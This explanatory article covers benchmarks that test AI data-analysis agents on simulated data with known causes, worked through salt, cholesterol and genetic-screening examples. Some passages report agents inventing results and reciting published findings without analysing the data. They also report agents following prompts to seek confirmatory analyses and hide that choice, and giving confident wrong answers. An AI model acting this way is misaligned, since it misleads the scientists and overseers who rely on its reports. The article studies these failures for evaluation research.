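# Synthetic datasets with known causal structure as tests of AI data analysis

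## What does it mean to test an AI analyst on data whose causes are known?

A synthetic dataset with known causal structure is a set of simulated measurements whose author decided, before generating the data, which variables affect which others and by how much. Researchers who develop statistical methods for causal questions rely heavily on such data. Some now also use it to test AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by themselves, writing and running code. The agent gets some files and a question and returns a number. The test's author can work out the correct number because they know how the data was generated.

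Outside a test, nobody can check an analyst's answer against the true one. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), OpenAI's benchmark of simulated problems in computational biology, describes a task in which the agent receives five tables from a screening programme for a recessive genetic disease: the adults who took the test, a roster of possible partners, calibration controls, a description of what the assay looks for, and the raw readings. Among other things, the agent has to report the probability that a couple conceives an affected child when one parent, of African ancestry, has tested negative and the other comes from the roster. The correct answer is 0.00277, which Li and Ho know because they simulated the patients. An agent that mistook lookalike readings for real carriers, or that used only the partners with test results, would return a different small number that looked just as plausible.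 With real patients, a clinic could read the agent's code or hire a second analyst, but two analysts can share a mistake, and none of the five tables contains the true risk.

A dataset's data-generating process is the set of rules that produced it, including random noise. A structural causal model is a convenient way to write these rules down. It has one equation per variable, which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. In *CausalDS*, another benchmark for agents, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) build every test problem on such a model and hide the correct answers, which follow from the model, from the agent. The equations also determine what an intervention does. Forcing a variable to some value means replacing its equation with that value and leaving every other equation unchanged, and the effect is whatever then changes in the variables that depend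 on it.

### One dataset, three estimates

A model with four variables is small enough to solve by hand:

```
Z = noise
X = Z + noise
Y = X + 2Z + noise
C = X + Y + noise
```

Every noise term has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others. Suppose Z is age, X is salt intake, Y is blood pressure and C is the protein in a patient's urine, all on arbitrary scales. An agent receives a large table with these four columns and has to find the effect of X on Y.

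The third equation contains the answer, which is that raising X by one unit while leaving Z alone raises Y by 1. The estimand, the exact quantity that the analysis should estimate, is the average change in Y when someone intervenes to raise X by one unit. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, ask researchers to state the estimand "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model". "The coefficient on X" would not meet this requirement, because the agent can run several regressions on this table and each has its own coefficient on X.

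Suppose the agent regresses Y on X alone. The slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. X is the sum of two independent noise terms, so its variance is 2. Y contains X once, which contributes 2 to the covariance, and Z twice, which contributes another 2 because X and Z have covariance 1. The slope is therefore 4/2 = 2, double the true effect, because the agent left out Z, which is a confounder (a common cause of the treatment and the outcome). People whose salt intake is one unit higher are also, on average, half a unit older, and that half unit of age adds 1 to their blood pressure regardless of salt intake.

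Including Z in the regression gives the correct estimate. The rest of Y is noise independent of X and Z, so the regression recovers the third equation's coefficients, 1 for X and 2 for Z.

A diligent agent might also control for C, assuming that more control variables are safer. If *e* is the noise in Y and *f* is the noise in C, substituting the equation for Y into the one for C gives C = 2X + 2Z + *e* + *f*. Someone who knows X, Z and C therefore knows the sum *e* + *f*, and since the two terms have equal variance, the best guess of *e* is half that sum. The best prediction of Y becomes X + 2Z + ½(C − 2X − 2Z), which simplifies to Z + ½C, so the coefficient of X is 0. C is a collider, a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it creates a false association between them. Among patients of the same age with the same protein level, those who eat more salt tend to have lower blood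 pressure than their salt would predict, because otherwise their protein would be higher. In this model, that false negative association exactly cancels the true effect.

| Regression of Y on | Coefficient on X | Variance of Y left unexplained | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 3 | ignores a common cause |
| X and Z | 1 | 1 | none |
| X, Z and C | 0 | ½ | adjusts for a common effect |

As the third column shows, the regression that makes salt look harmless fits the data best of the three, so an agent that chose by goodness of fit would confidently choose the wrong one.

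Luque-Fernandez, Schomaker and colleagues (2018) gave a version of this example with realistic units in *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data*. They simulated 1,000 patients in whom each gram of daily sodium raises systolic blood pressure by 1.05 mmHg, with age as the confounder and urinary protein as the collider. Regressing blood pressure on sodium alone gave an estimate of 3.96. Adding age changed it to 1.04, and adding protein as well changed it to −0.90, so that salt appeared to protect against high blood pressure. The derivation above predicts −0.91 with their coefficients, which is also the average they got over 1,000 repetitions with 10,000 patients each. The three models scored 7,363, 2,808 and 1,303 on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit on which lower is better, so the worst model for a doctor's purposes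 again fitted best.

The analyst needs knowledge from outside the table to tell a confounder from a collider. Luque-Fernandez and colleagues point out that a collider can satisfy a traditional rule of thumb for identifying confounders, which is that the variable is associated with both exposure and outcome and does not lie on the path between them. Here the analyst has to know that protein in the urine results from high blood pressure. A fair test must therefore give the agent that information, through the prompt, the column descriptions or some clue in the files.

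Leaving C out of the regression does not always avoid the problem. If the table holds only patients with high protein, because only they came to the clinic, the selection of rows has already introduced the bias. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (2025) gives the "obesity paradox" as a possible example. Obesity is associated with higher mortality in the general population, but often with lower mortality among older or chronically ill people. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, stress that an estimate with this bias does not describe a causal relationship in any population, including the one the data came from.

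The 2 from the first regression is wrong in a different way. It is a good estimate of how much higher to expect a person's blood pressure to be if we learn that they eat one unit more salt, which an insurer might want to know. It is wrong only as an estimate of how much their blood pressure would change if they ate more salt.

Without the Z column, the table still fits the original model, in which the effect of X is 1. It fits equally well a model with no confounder, in which Y = 2X plus noise of variance 3 and the effect is 2. If all the noise is normally distributed, the two models generate X, Y and C with the same joint distribution, so more rows would not help distinguish them. The effect is then not identifiable, which means that the data and the stated assumptions are not enough to determine it. Under the general test in *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments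 for Broader Adoption* (Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025), a causal quantity is identifiable if any two admissible models that match on everything observable also match on that quantity. When the quantity is not identifiable, a competent analyst declines to give an estimate, and Leban and colleagues deliberately include questions of this kind.

With Z back in place, the author can write an answer key, the value against which the grader compares a submission. This can be either the true effect in the simulation or the estimate that the correct analysis recovers from the sample. The two differ because a finite sample never matches its source exactly. In the simulation by Luque-Fernandez and colleagues, the true effect was 1.05, but the correct regression on their 1,000 patients returned 1.039. Li and Ho use the estimate, recovered from the files the agent can see, because otherwise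 an agent could do everything right and still fail because of the random draw.

### Why real data cannot supply the key

The right answer can't be looked up in real patient data, because a causal effect compares two outcomes, only one of which ever happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: nobody can observe the same unit both with and without the treatment, so nobody can observe the treatment's effect on that unit. Stef van Buuren gives an example in the section *Problem of causal inference* of his textbook. A patient, Joyce, gets the standard treatment and lives for another four years. She would have died after one year with the new surgery, but real data could never include that outcome.

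People get around this in daily life. In Holland's example, someone flicks a light switch, the room lights up, and nobody doubts the cause. This assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, which is doubtful if the light has been flickering on and off all evening. For patients, researchers usually estimate an average effect over a population instead of individual effects, using some people to learn about the outcome with treatment and others to learn about the outcome without it. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how people ended up in each group. If a lottery had set salt intake in the four-variable model, age would no longer influence X, and the simple regression of Y on X would give the correct effect of 1. In the observational table, older people eat more salt, and the same regression gives 2.

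An analyst who knows about age can correct for it, but no analyst of real observational data can be sure that age was the only thing to correct for. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that the field needs assumptions beyond those of ordinary associational statistics, and Holland adds that these assumptions are usually untestable. A grader marking an agent's estimate from such data would have to make them too, so the "correct" value would be another analyst's estimate, with any errors that analyst had made.

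Randomised trials are the best real substitute, but they provide only an imperfect check. Poinsot and colleagues point out that trials are slow and expensive, that researchers cannot ethically assign people to harmful treatments, that participants drop out for reasons related to the outcome, and that results from a controlled setting may not generalise. A few studies have paired a trial with observational data so that analysts could compare the two, but these datasets are too few, and from too few domains, to support general conclusions about a method. Even a flawless trial estimates only an average effect, with sampling error. Poinsot and colleagues also note that no real evaluation dataset exists for questions about what would have happened to a particular individual.

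In a simulation, Joyce has both outcomes. Suppose a person in the four-variable model has a Z of 0.5 and noise in Y of 0.2. Y is 1.2 if X is set to 0, and 2.2 if X is set to 1 with everything else about the person unchanged. The simulation's author can make this comparison for every row and calculate the effect. Poinsot and colleagues conclude that synthetic experiments are essential for judging causal methods, but concede that a simulator contains only the features its author knows how to model. Whether success on simulated files carries over to real ones has to be tested separately.

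### Two hopes

Knowing the causes makes grading possible. Benchmark designers also want it to ensure that right answers come from correct analysis. In *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), OpenAI expresses confidence that a right answer depends on the correct analysis and not on "exploiting a shortcut or matching an arbitrary author preference".

A shortcut is a way to reach the accepted answer without doing the analysis the problem is meant to test. In the four-variable example, a grader who accepts anything between 0.8 and 1.2 will reject both the agent that omitted age and the agent that adjusted for protein. Knowing the causes doesn't guarantee these rejections, because they depend on the chosen coefficients. If the third equation had 0.1Z instead of 2Z, the regression that ignores age would give 1.05 and pass. An agent might also reach 1 with no analysis, by guessing that the simulation's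 author chose a round number. Simulation lets the author run the wrong analyses in advance and change the coefficients until their results fall outside the accepted range.

An author preference is a choice that other competent analysts could reasonably have made differently. One analyst puts X and Z into a regression. Another sorts the patients into narrow bands of Z, measures the slope within each band and averages the slopes. A third drops the rows with the most extreme values of X before starting. All three get about 1, and all three should pass. With messy historical data, such choices often change the result, and OpenAI criticizes existing biology benchmarks because an agent can fail for picking a cutoff as defensible as the author's. With simulated data, the author can check whether reasonable choices give similar results, and alter the data if they don't.

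Simulating the data does not protect against a vague question. If the prompt asked only for "the relationship between salt and blood pressure", 2 would be a fair answer, but an agent that gave it would fail because whoever wrote the question meant a different quantity.

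## Why not grade an AI analyst against a published analysis?

The usual alternative to simulation is to take a real dataset that a scientist has already analysed and use the scientist's result as the answer key. This approach keeps the gaps and oddities of real data, requires no simulator, and uses work that reviewers may already have checked. However, any error in the scientist's result is also an error in the answer key.

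In the salt example, a published study might have adjusted for both age and urinary protein and reported that salt has no effect on blood pressure. A benchmark built on this study would use 0 as its answer key. It would fail an agent that correctly leaves protein out and gets 1, and pass an agent that repeats the study's mistake. The score measures agreement with the study, which is the same as correctness only if the study is right.

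Errors in published analyses do the most harm to comparisons between high-scoring agents. If one in five of the analyses used as answer keys is wrong, a flawless agent scores 80%. An agent that has learned the field's habits from its literature, including the mistakes, could score 100% and appear to be the better analyst.

Outright mistakes are only part of the problem, because competent analysts can get different answers from the same data without making any obvious ones.

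### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 research teams the same dataset and asked them whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026).

Suppose a benchmark's author had used one expert team's verdict as the answer key and graded another against it. Of the 812 ordered pairs of teams, 452 have matching verdicts, so the second team would pass 56% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss.

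The 56% probably exaggerates the disagreement, since two teams with nearly the same estimate can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. But teams' estimates can also differ substantially, as they did when Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same question about immigration policy.

Bertran and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to an accumulation of reasonable decisions rather than to error or lack of expertise. This is hard to confirm, because nobody knows how much a referee's decision really depends on skin tone, so nobody can show that the nine teams were as reasonable as the twenty. Either way, a benchmark's author can't tell from a team's report whether its verdict would make a good answer key. Using the majority verdict wouldn't solve this, since analysts with the same training can share a mistake.

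### The same exercise with AI analysts

Studies with human teams take months or years to coordinate, so researchers rarely run them and can't easily rerun them to find out what caused the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues instead used AI agents to analyse three datasets: the soccer data, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and a long series of American election surveys. With the surveys, the agents had to test whether ideology and policy positions are more closely linked among people who watch more TV news.

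Each agent received the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to report. For the soccer data, this was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Specifying the quantity removed one harmless source of disagreement, in which one analyst reports a difference in probabilities and another an odds ratio. The agent decided everything else, including which rows to drop, which variables to control for, which model to fit and how to calculate the uncertainty.

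The researchers varied the language model and the prompt. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, which newer models have since surpassed. Of the five prompts, one was neutral, one told the agent to suspect that the hypothesis was false, and one told it to assume that the hypothesis was true. The fourth told it to search exhaustively for the technically defensible analysis that most favoured the hypothesis. The fifth and most extreme prompt made the same demand in capital letters and told the agent not to mention it in the report.

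In pilot runs, some agents invented their results, and others recited the published soccer finding without analysing the file. Bertran and colleagues therefore had an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its own prompt, read the full transcript of every run, including the code and its output. The auditor scored 13 aspects of the method and gave an overall verdict. It passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%). It rejected between 21% and 23% of runs under the neutral, sceptical and hopeful prompts, and 53% and 57% under the two prompts that asked for confirmation.

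A run passed if the auditor judged its method acceptable, but its estimate could still be wrong. The auditor also did not consistently notice when an agent got the direction of its own result backwards, which happened in under 1% of analyses, so the researchers corrected these cases with a script that compared signs. Sonnet 4.5, which audited its own work as well as that of the other three models, had the lowest rejection rate of the four, at 18%. Perhaps it was the best analyst, or perhaps it did well because the auditor had the same idea of what a good analysis looks like.

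Even among runs that passed the same auditor, agents given the same election survey data, hypothesis and estimand produced estimates ranging from negative to positive. Bertran and colleagues traced the spread to ordinary choices, such as how many variables to control for and whether to pool different election years.

The share of runs in which the AI analyst declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the most extreme prompt than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. The programming trial showed the largest shift even though it was randomised, so confounding should not be an issue. An analyst of a randomised trial must still decide how to handle tasks with a recorded time of zero and whether to adjust for the size of the task. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the shift varied between datasets because the underlying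 effects differ in strength. Removing the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it.

These large shifts are a poor guide to how much honest analysts disagree, because the two most extreme prompts explicitly asked for a biased search. Telling the agent to expect a yes or a no made only a modest difference. But on the election surveys, the p-values varied widely under all five prompts, including the neutral one, so agents disagreed even without encouragement.

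Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents the documented method of one of the original soccer teams, while allowing them to depart from it where they saw reason to. The agents' estimates then clustered around that team's. They tried this with only one team, but it suggests a problem with using a published result as an answer key. Agents given the published method will tend to reproduce the result, but the test then mostly measures whether they can follow instructions. Leaving the method open tests their judgement, but good analysts may then reach a different result from the published one.

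### Keys taken from experts

BixBench, a benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, lets an AI agent choose its own method. *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) describes how FutureHouse collected 53 real analyses from bioinformaticians, each with a hypothesis, the data and the code the analyst had run. A language model then drafted questions from the record of each analysis. Analysts approved, edited or rejected the drafts, which left 296 questions. This review could remove bad questions, but each answer still depended on one analyst's choices about how to analyse the data. An agent that passes has reached the same result as that analyst, possibly by a different method.

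Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) credits BixBench with grading conclusions instead of methods, but objects that each conclusion depends on one scientist's subjective choices. Research on metformin, a common diabetes drug, shows how much published conclusions can vary. In 2011 a paper reported a genetic variant that predicted which patients would respond to the drug, and the finding held up in two cohorts. A year later, researchers tested the variant in people with pre-diabetes and found no such effect. A 2012 meta-analysis of five cohorts concluded that the effect was real but smaller than first reported. The answer key for a benchmark question about this variant would depend on which paper the question writer had read. Because the studies involved different patients, differences in analysis can't explain all of the disagreement,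 but a key taken from any one study would still reflect that study's peculiarities.

Low scores on BixBench are ambiguous for the same reason. When an agent fails a question, it may have botched the analysis or made a defensible choice that the original analyst didn't make, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. In March 2025, the better of the two models that Rodriques and colleagues tested got 17% of the open-answer questions right. Those models are long obsolete, but *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) still used BixBench as one of its two main tests in September 2026.

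Anthropic describes BLADE (Gu and colleagues, 2024) as a benchmark that gives an agent a dataset and an open-ended task, then checks whether its analytic steps resemble a human scientist's. Comparing steps can catch an agent that adjusted for a collider but still got a plausible number. But it rewards resemblance even more directly than BixBench does. If the expert also adjusted for the collider, the agent gets credit for making the same mistake, and it gets no credit for a sound approach that no expert thought of.

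*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 questions on 139 real datasets from 73 published papers and three textbooks. For each question, the agent has to submit both a research design and an estimate, and the graders score them separately. One question is whether voting in a November 2007 municipal election made people more likely to vote in a January 2008 primary. People who vote in November differ in many ways from people who don't, so confounders would bias a direct comparison. But before the November election, a mail programme sent randomly chosen households letters encouraging them to vote. Because the letters were assigned at random, if the people who got them also voted more in January, the likely reason is that more of them had voted in November.

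A variable used this way is called an instrument. It shifts the treatment by chance and affects the outcome only through the treatment. To get full marks for the design, the agent must name the letters as the instrument, identify the treatment and the outcome, and recognise that the estimate applies only to people whose November turnout the letters changed.

The graders require the agent's list of control variables to contain a minimal set that the design needs and nothing from a list of harmful controls, such as colliders. An agent that adds a harmless extra variable still passes.

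Sawarni and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 on all 174 questions. The table leaves out the single question about a randomised trial.

| Research design | Questions | Right type of design | Whole design right | Median error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences (compares changes over time in treated and untreated groups) | 67 | 94.0% | 59.7% | 9.7% |
| Regression discontinuity (compares cases just above and just below a cutoff) | 44 | 95.5% | 11.4% | 21.0% |
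| Adjustment for measured confounders | 40 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 86.4% | 36.4% | 50.1% |

The model chose the right type of design for 81% of the questions but got every part of the design right for only 38%. Even so, 83% of its estimates fell inside the reference analysis's 95% confidence interval. At least 79 of the 174 answers would therefore have passed a benchmark that checked only the estimate, even though the graders marked their designs wrong.

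It is less clear whether passing them would have been wrong. Some of the design errors are serious. In 24 cases, all from the same study of home visits to young children, the model treated observational data as a randomised trial and controlled for nothing. Others look more like differences in vocabulary. On 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, the model chose the right type of design but called the effect at the cutoff a "local" average effect, where the answer key says "conditional". Sawarni and colleagues think the model confused this effect with the one that an instrument identifies. They may be right, but changing the label wouldn't change the estimate.

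The numerical key may be wrong, or only one of several defensible answers. Sawarni and colleagues selected papers with a clear and defensible design, but they concede that other designs may be defensible for the same question, and that equally valid estimation choices could give different reference numbers. The designs also rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm. For example, if the letters of 2007 also reminded some people to vote in January, the published effect is too large, and so is the key. An agent that passes has shown the useful skill of recognising the paper's design and carrying it out roughly as published. The separate scores help to locate where the agent and the paper diverge, but they can't be used to determine which is right.

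### Keys that someone measured

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the best answer to these problems that still uses real data. Its BioMysteryBench has 99 questions, written by domain experts, whose answer keys are facts that somebody controlled or measured independently of the analysis. One question is which virus has infected a patient, given the RNA in a sample, and the key comes from a separate laboratory test. Another is which gene the experimenters disabled in some of the samples. Others are which samples come from a given person's mother and father, and which organ a set of cells came from.

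The agent can use any method, and it passes if its answer is right, even if every expert disagrees. The answer key can still be wrong, for example if a laboratory swapped two samples, but it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of cutoff or control variables.

A fact can be true but impossible to recover from the files, for instance if the virus left no trace in the patient's sample. Anthropic therefore required every question's author to submit a notebook showing that the signal is there. Showing this is much easier than answering the question, because an author who knows which gene the experimenters disabled only has to check that its activity fell, while the agent has to search thousands of genes. For the same reason, as Anthropic acknowledges, the notebook doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the answer from scratch.

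Up to five experts then attempted each question. Anthropic calls 76 of the 99 questions "human-solvable" because at least one expert solved each of them. No expert solved the other 23, a count that excludes four questions Anthropic removed as faulty. If no model solves one of the 23 either, nobody can tell whether it is impossible or just very hard.

Comparisons with people are tricky because the experts' results define the two groups of tasks. Anthropic writes that Claude outperforms panels of five experts on a meaningful fraction of the harder tasks. The harder tasks are the ones on which the panel scored zero, so one correct answer is enough to beat it. On the other 76, the panel as a whole has a perfect score by definition, which is more than a typical expert working alone would get.

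In Anthropic's April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the human-solvable questions and 23.5% on the rest, where Claude Mythos Preview scored highest at 30%. The newest scores come from *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a leaderboard run by Vals AI, which tests models from many developers. As of 5 November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81.1%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6%. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 tied for third with 79.3%.

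The order of these five models means little. Each score is the mean of three runs, and Vals AI's published error counts imply 90 questions per run instead of 99. That makes 270 attempts per model, and the leader got five more right than the models tied for third. The scores are hard to compare with those from April because Vals AI combines the easier and harder questions, uses its own testing setup and has another AI model judge the answers. It also counts a refusal by a biology safety filter as a failure, so a model can lose points on a question it could have answered.

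The repeated attempts are more informative. Anthropic gave each model five tries at every question. Of the human-solvable questions that Opus 4.6 got right at least once, it got 86% right at least four times. Of the harder questions it got right at least once, it got 44% right at least four times and another 44% only once or twice. Together with the average score, these percentages imply that Opus 4.6 solved only nine of the harder questions at least once: four reliably, four apparently by luck, and one in between. Nine questions is a small sample, but every model Anthropic tested showed the same pattern. If an agent gets a question right in only one attempt out of five, a scientist who runs it once on data with no answer key will usually get a wrong answer.

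With real data, an AI analyst might also find the original source instead of doing the analysis. *Scientific Agents* (2026), which used 60 of the questions to test whether specialised prompts help, notes that the rules forbid looking up the original datasets online. Such a rule works only if someone checks that agents follow it.

The notebooks also contain no questions whose correct answer is "the data cannot tell us," because every author has to show that the signal exists. An agent therefore never gains by abstaining, and the benchmark can't test whether it recognizes when it should. This matters because Vals AI found that when models fail, they overwhelmingly give confident wrong answers instead of expressing uncertainty. Leban and colleagues can include unanswerable questions in their synthetic benchmark because their equations determine which questions the data can answer.

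The biggest gap is in questions about the size of causal effects. BioMysteryBench can include a question about which gene the experimenters disabled, because that is on record. A question about how much disabling that gene changed another gene's activity needs a separate measurement of the change. Without one, the answer key would have to come from an analysis of the same data, and it would again be a scientist's conclusion. An answer key for the effect of salt on blood pressure is even harder to obtain, because no laboratory test measures that effect in a patient and few datasets come with a matching randomised trial.

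Real data can come with a numerical answer known in advance. A laboratory could mix two tissues in a ratio of 30 to 70 and ask the agent for the ratio, and the answer key would be as reliable as any in the benchmark. But the laboratory could not decide in advance how strongly salt will affect the blood pressure of real patients, so a question whose answer is a preset effect size needs simulated patients.

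## How is a synthetic analysis problem built and graded?

OpenAI has built two benchmarks entirely from simulated data, GeneBench in April 2026 and the harder GeneBench-Pro in June. A problem's author starts with a decision that would depend on the data, such as whether to develop a drug against a certain protein, and chooses an estimand that would inform it. The author then writes equations to generate the data. The files have to contain enough information to work out the estimand, but the obvious analysis should give the wrong answer.

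*GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) gives the full equations for one problem, about the genetics of LDL cholesterol, so readers can follow its construction from start to finish.

### Simulating the patients

A drug developer who hears that a genetic variant raises LDL wants to know whether the effect is real and how large it is. Li and Ho take situations like this from the literature and from experts' experience, but avoid well-known textbook examples, because a model might have memorised the solution. Here the estimand is the average difference in untreated LDL per copy of the variant, among everyone who was invited to a study. Three equations describe the cholesterol readings:

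```
U = 115 + 0.55(age − 55) + 1.25(BMI − 27) + 2.5 sex + 4 ancestry + 10.8 G + noise
C = U + noise
L = U − statin × (16 + 24 refill + noise) + noise
```

U is a person's LDL without treatment, in milligrams per decilitre. G is the number of copies of variant 42 the person has (0, 1 or 2). Variant 42 is the only one of the 60 variants in the data that affects LDL. C is a rough reading from a capillary blood sample taken at the time of invitation, and L is a laboratory reading from a later clinic visit.

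In the third equation, statins lower L by 16 to 40 points on average, depending on how regularly the patient refills the prescription. People with high LDL are more likely to take statins, so treatment lowers many of the highest readings and hides part of the variant's effect.

Selection is another obstacle. Only 235 of the 520 invited people came to the clinic, so only they have a value of L. Attendance was 15% among the fifth of people with the lowest capillary readings and 76% among the fifth with the highest. An analysis of the attendees alone therefore describes the wrong population.

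Finally, the simulation copies variant 42 into columns 18 and 19 of the genetic data and damages both copies. In column 18, the zeros are missing for attendees with above-median capillary LDL. In column 19, some attendees with high capillary LDL have a 2 where they should have a 1. Because the damage depends on cholesterol, both columns are more strongly associated with it than the original is. An agent that picks the strongest association will therefore name the wrong variant.

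The files include a remedy for each obstacle, because otherwise the estimand would not be identifiable. An audit file gives the LDL of 100 attendees before treatment, which shows how statins changed their readings. The main table gives age, travel distance, capillary LDL and other details for all 520 people, so an analyst can work out who tended to attend. Standard checks of genetic data catch the damaged columns. Column 18 has no reading for 15% of attendees, and column 19 has too few people with exactly one copy of the variant. The second fault is detectable because, in a population that mates at random, a variant's frequency determines how many people should have zero, one or two copies (Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium).

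The agent gets the main table, the audit file and a list of the variants. It has to report the number of the variant with the strongest association, that variant's effect on untreated LDL, and the average untreated LDL of the people invited. The prompt doesn't mention statins or low attendance.

### Working out the key

The reference analysis is the author's solution, which uses only the files that the agent can see. In the cholesterol problem, it uses the 100 audited patients to fit a regression that predicts untreated LDL from the laboratory reading, the capillary reading, the refill record and a few other variables. It then applies the regression to all 235 attendees.

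Next, the analysis estimates each person's probability of attending and gives each attendee a weight equal to the overall attendance rate (45%) divided by that probability. An attendee with a 15% chance of coming gets a weight of 3, because they represent many similar people who stayed at home. One with a 76% chance gets 0.6. The analysis then drops columns 18 and 19 and runs a weighted regression for each of the remaining variants.

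The resulting answer key is variant 42, an effect of 9.96 and an average LDL of 123.09. An agent has to name the variant exactly and come within 0.40 of the effect and 1.00 of the average.

The answer key is the effect estimated from the data, not the simulation's true effect of 10.8. The p-value that Li and Ho report for the variant implies a standard error of about 1, so a sound analysis could easily miss 10.8 by more than the allowed 0.40. An agent that somehow got hold of the equations and answered 10.8 would therefore fail. This choice makes the key depend on the author's analysis as well as on the simulation. Another sound method would fail if its estimate fell outside 9.56 to 10.36, even if that estimate were closer to the truth.

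### Rules for a fair problem

Small differences of opinion add up in a long analysis. Suppose a problem has six steps, and at each one a competent analyst has a 10% chance of making a defensible choice that the problem's author didn't foresee and that changes the answer. Only 53% of competent analysts would then pass. Li and Ho argue that benchmarks built on historical data can look difficult for this reason alone, and they designed GeneBench-Pro to avoid this. Most of their design rules guard against either failing a sound analysis or passing an unsound one.

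| Rule | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|
| An analyst can recover the key from the files | A correct analysis fails because of the random draw |
| The prompt and files support only one defensible answer | A pass depends on a preference for one workflow |
| Plausible mistakes and shortcuts give clearly different answers | A wrong analysis passes |
| The prompt defines the question but not the method | The agent only has to follow instructions, or has to guess what the question means |
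| Similar cutoffs for cleaning the data give the same result | A pass depends on an arbitrary cutoff |
| The author simulates all the data | The author can't control the difficulty or be sure of the answer |
| Early choices affect the final answer | The problem tests isolated steps instead of a whole analysis |
| The solution uses established methods | A pass requires a method peculiar to the benchmark |

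GeneBench already had versions of these eight rules, and GeneBench-Pro added three more. The agent must first work out how to read the data, such as which samples are valid and which scale a measurement uses, because otherwise it could apply a sound model to the wrong data. The problem's author must run other workflows that an expert might choose, to separate reasonable alternatives from mistakes. Agents that fail in trials should fail at different points, because if they all fail at the same point, the problem tests only one hard step.

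Li and Ho define a decision point as a point where a plausible wrong choice would change the answer. The cholesterol problem has three, and problems in GeneBench-Pro have between 3 and 13, with a median of 6. Li and Ho count a decision point only if a careful analyst could resolve it from the files. Opening an awkward file format doesn't count, and several checks that serve the same correction count once.

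The cholesterol problem only just satisfies the rule about cutoffs. The reference analysis removes any variant with a Hardy–Weinberg p-value below 10⁻⁶, and the p-value for column 19 is 5.1 × 10⁻⁷. An analyst who used a cutoff of 10⁻⁷ would keep the column and name the wrong variant. But a careful analyst would probably still be suspicious of the column, because the chance of a p-value that low in any of 60 undamaged columns is about 1 in 30,000.

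The rules for the prompt also conflict, because a shorter prompt leaves more for the agent to work out but more room for a reasonable misreading. Some choices have no correct answer in the data, so the prompt has to settle them. In one public problem, the agent must decide whether to recommend an invented cancer drug for patients whose tumours depend on a large rearrangement of DNA (a structural variant). In OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro Case Study* (2026), the simulated registry has 2,400 cases in seven tables, and no column directly identifies these patients. The agent has to find them, but the prompt sets how much toxicity a benefit is worth. That prompt, which appears in OpenAI's *Sa loob ng Genebench-Pro* (2026), a Filipino-language page of case studies, defines the drug's net value as its benefit in percentage points minus 0.35 times the risk of serious toxicity. If the drug helped an extra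 12% of patients and 20% had to stop taking it because of toxicity, its net value would be 12 − 7 = 5 and the agent should recommend it. A doctor who weighted benefit and toxicity equally would get 12 − 20 = −8 and not recommend it, so without the 0.35, passing could depend on whether the agent shared the problem author's values.

### The workspace and the grader

The agent works in an isolated Linux container with no internet access, where it can write and run code using the usual statistical libraries for Python and R. GeneBench-Pro also provides specialised genetics software, which GeneBench did not, although Li and Ho designed the problems so that agents don't need it. The testing setup imposes no time limit of its own.

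The agent must return one JSON object with a named field for each answer and one for a short description of the method. A Python script then checks the answers. Codes and names must match the answer key exactly, numbers must fall within a set distance of the key's values, and the agent passes only if every answer is correct. Most models get ten attempts at each problem, each from a fresh start, and their score is the average pass rate across problems. The average excludes attempts that end in a technical or formatting error.

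All the public prompts include the same warning, which begins "These data came from a real experiment" and then tells the agent that the quality of its reasoning will affect its grade and that it shouldn't take shortcuts. The first two statements are false, since the data are simulated and the script ignores the description of the method. Li and Ho don't explain the wording, but presumably they want agents to treat the files as real data instead of trying to guess how the simulator works. One of the prompts reproduced by OpenAI reveals that the data are artificial by describing its gene names as "synthetic benchmark labels" shortly before the warning.

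The main alternative to a script is a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. A person or another AI model reads the agent's work and awards points for each item. A rubric for the cholesterol problem might give one point for correcting for statins, one for reweighting the attendees and one for removing the damaged columns. OpenAI prefers a script because rubric scores can vary with the judge and with how much the agent writes. A judge might also give credit to an agent that describes the attendance problem at length but never corrects for it.

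However, a script gives no partial credit. An agent that makes six of seven decisions correctly gets the same zero as one that fails at the first. Li and Ho defend this by arguing that an analysis with the wrong conclusion hasn't automated the scientist's work. This is reasonable for measuring whether an agent can work unsupervised, but it makes the score less useful for finding out what the agent needs to learn. They may add scores for individual stages while keeping the overall pass rate as the main measure.

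The script also can't detect how an agent reached its answer. Sawarni and colleagues therefore grade the research design separately, while GeneBench-Pro relies on the problem's author to make sure that bad designs don't produce passing answers.

### A public example: carrier screening

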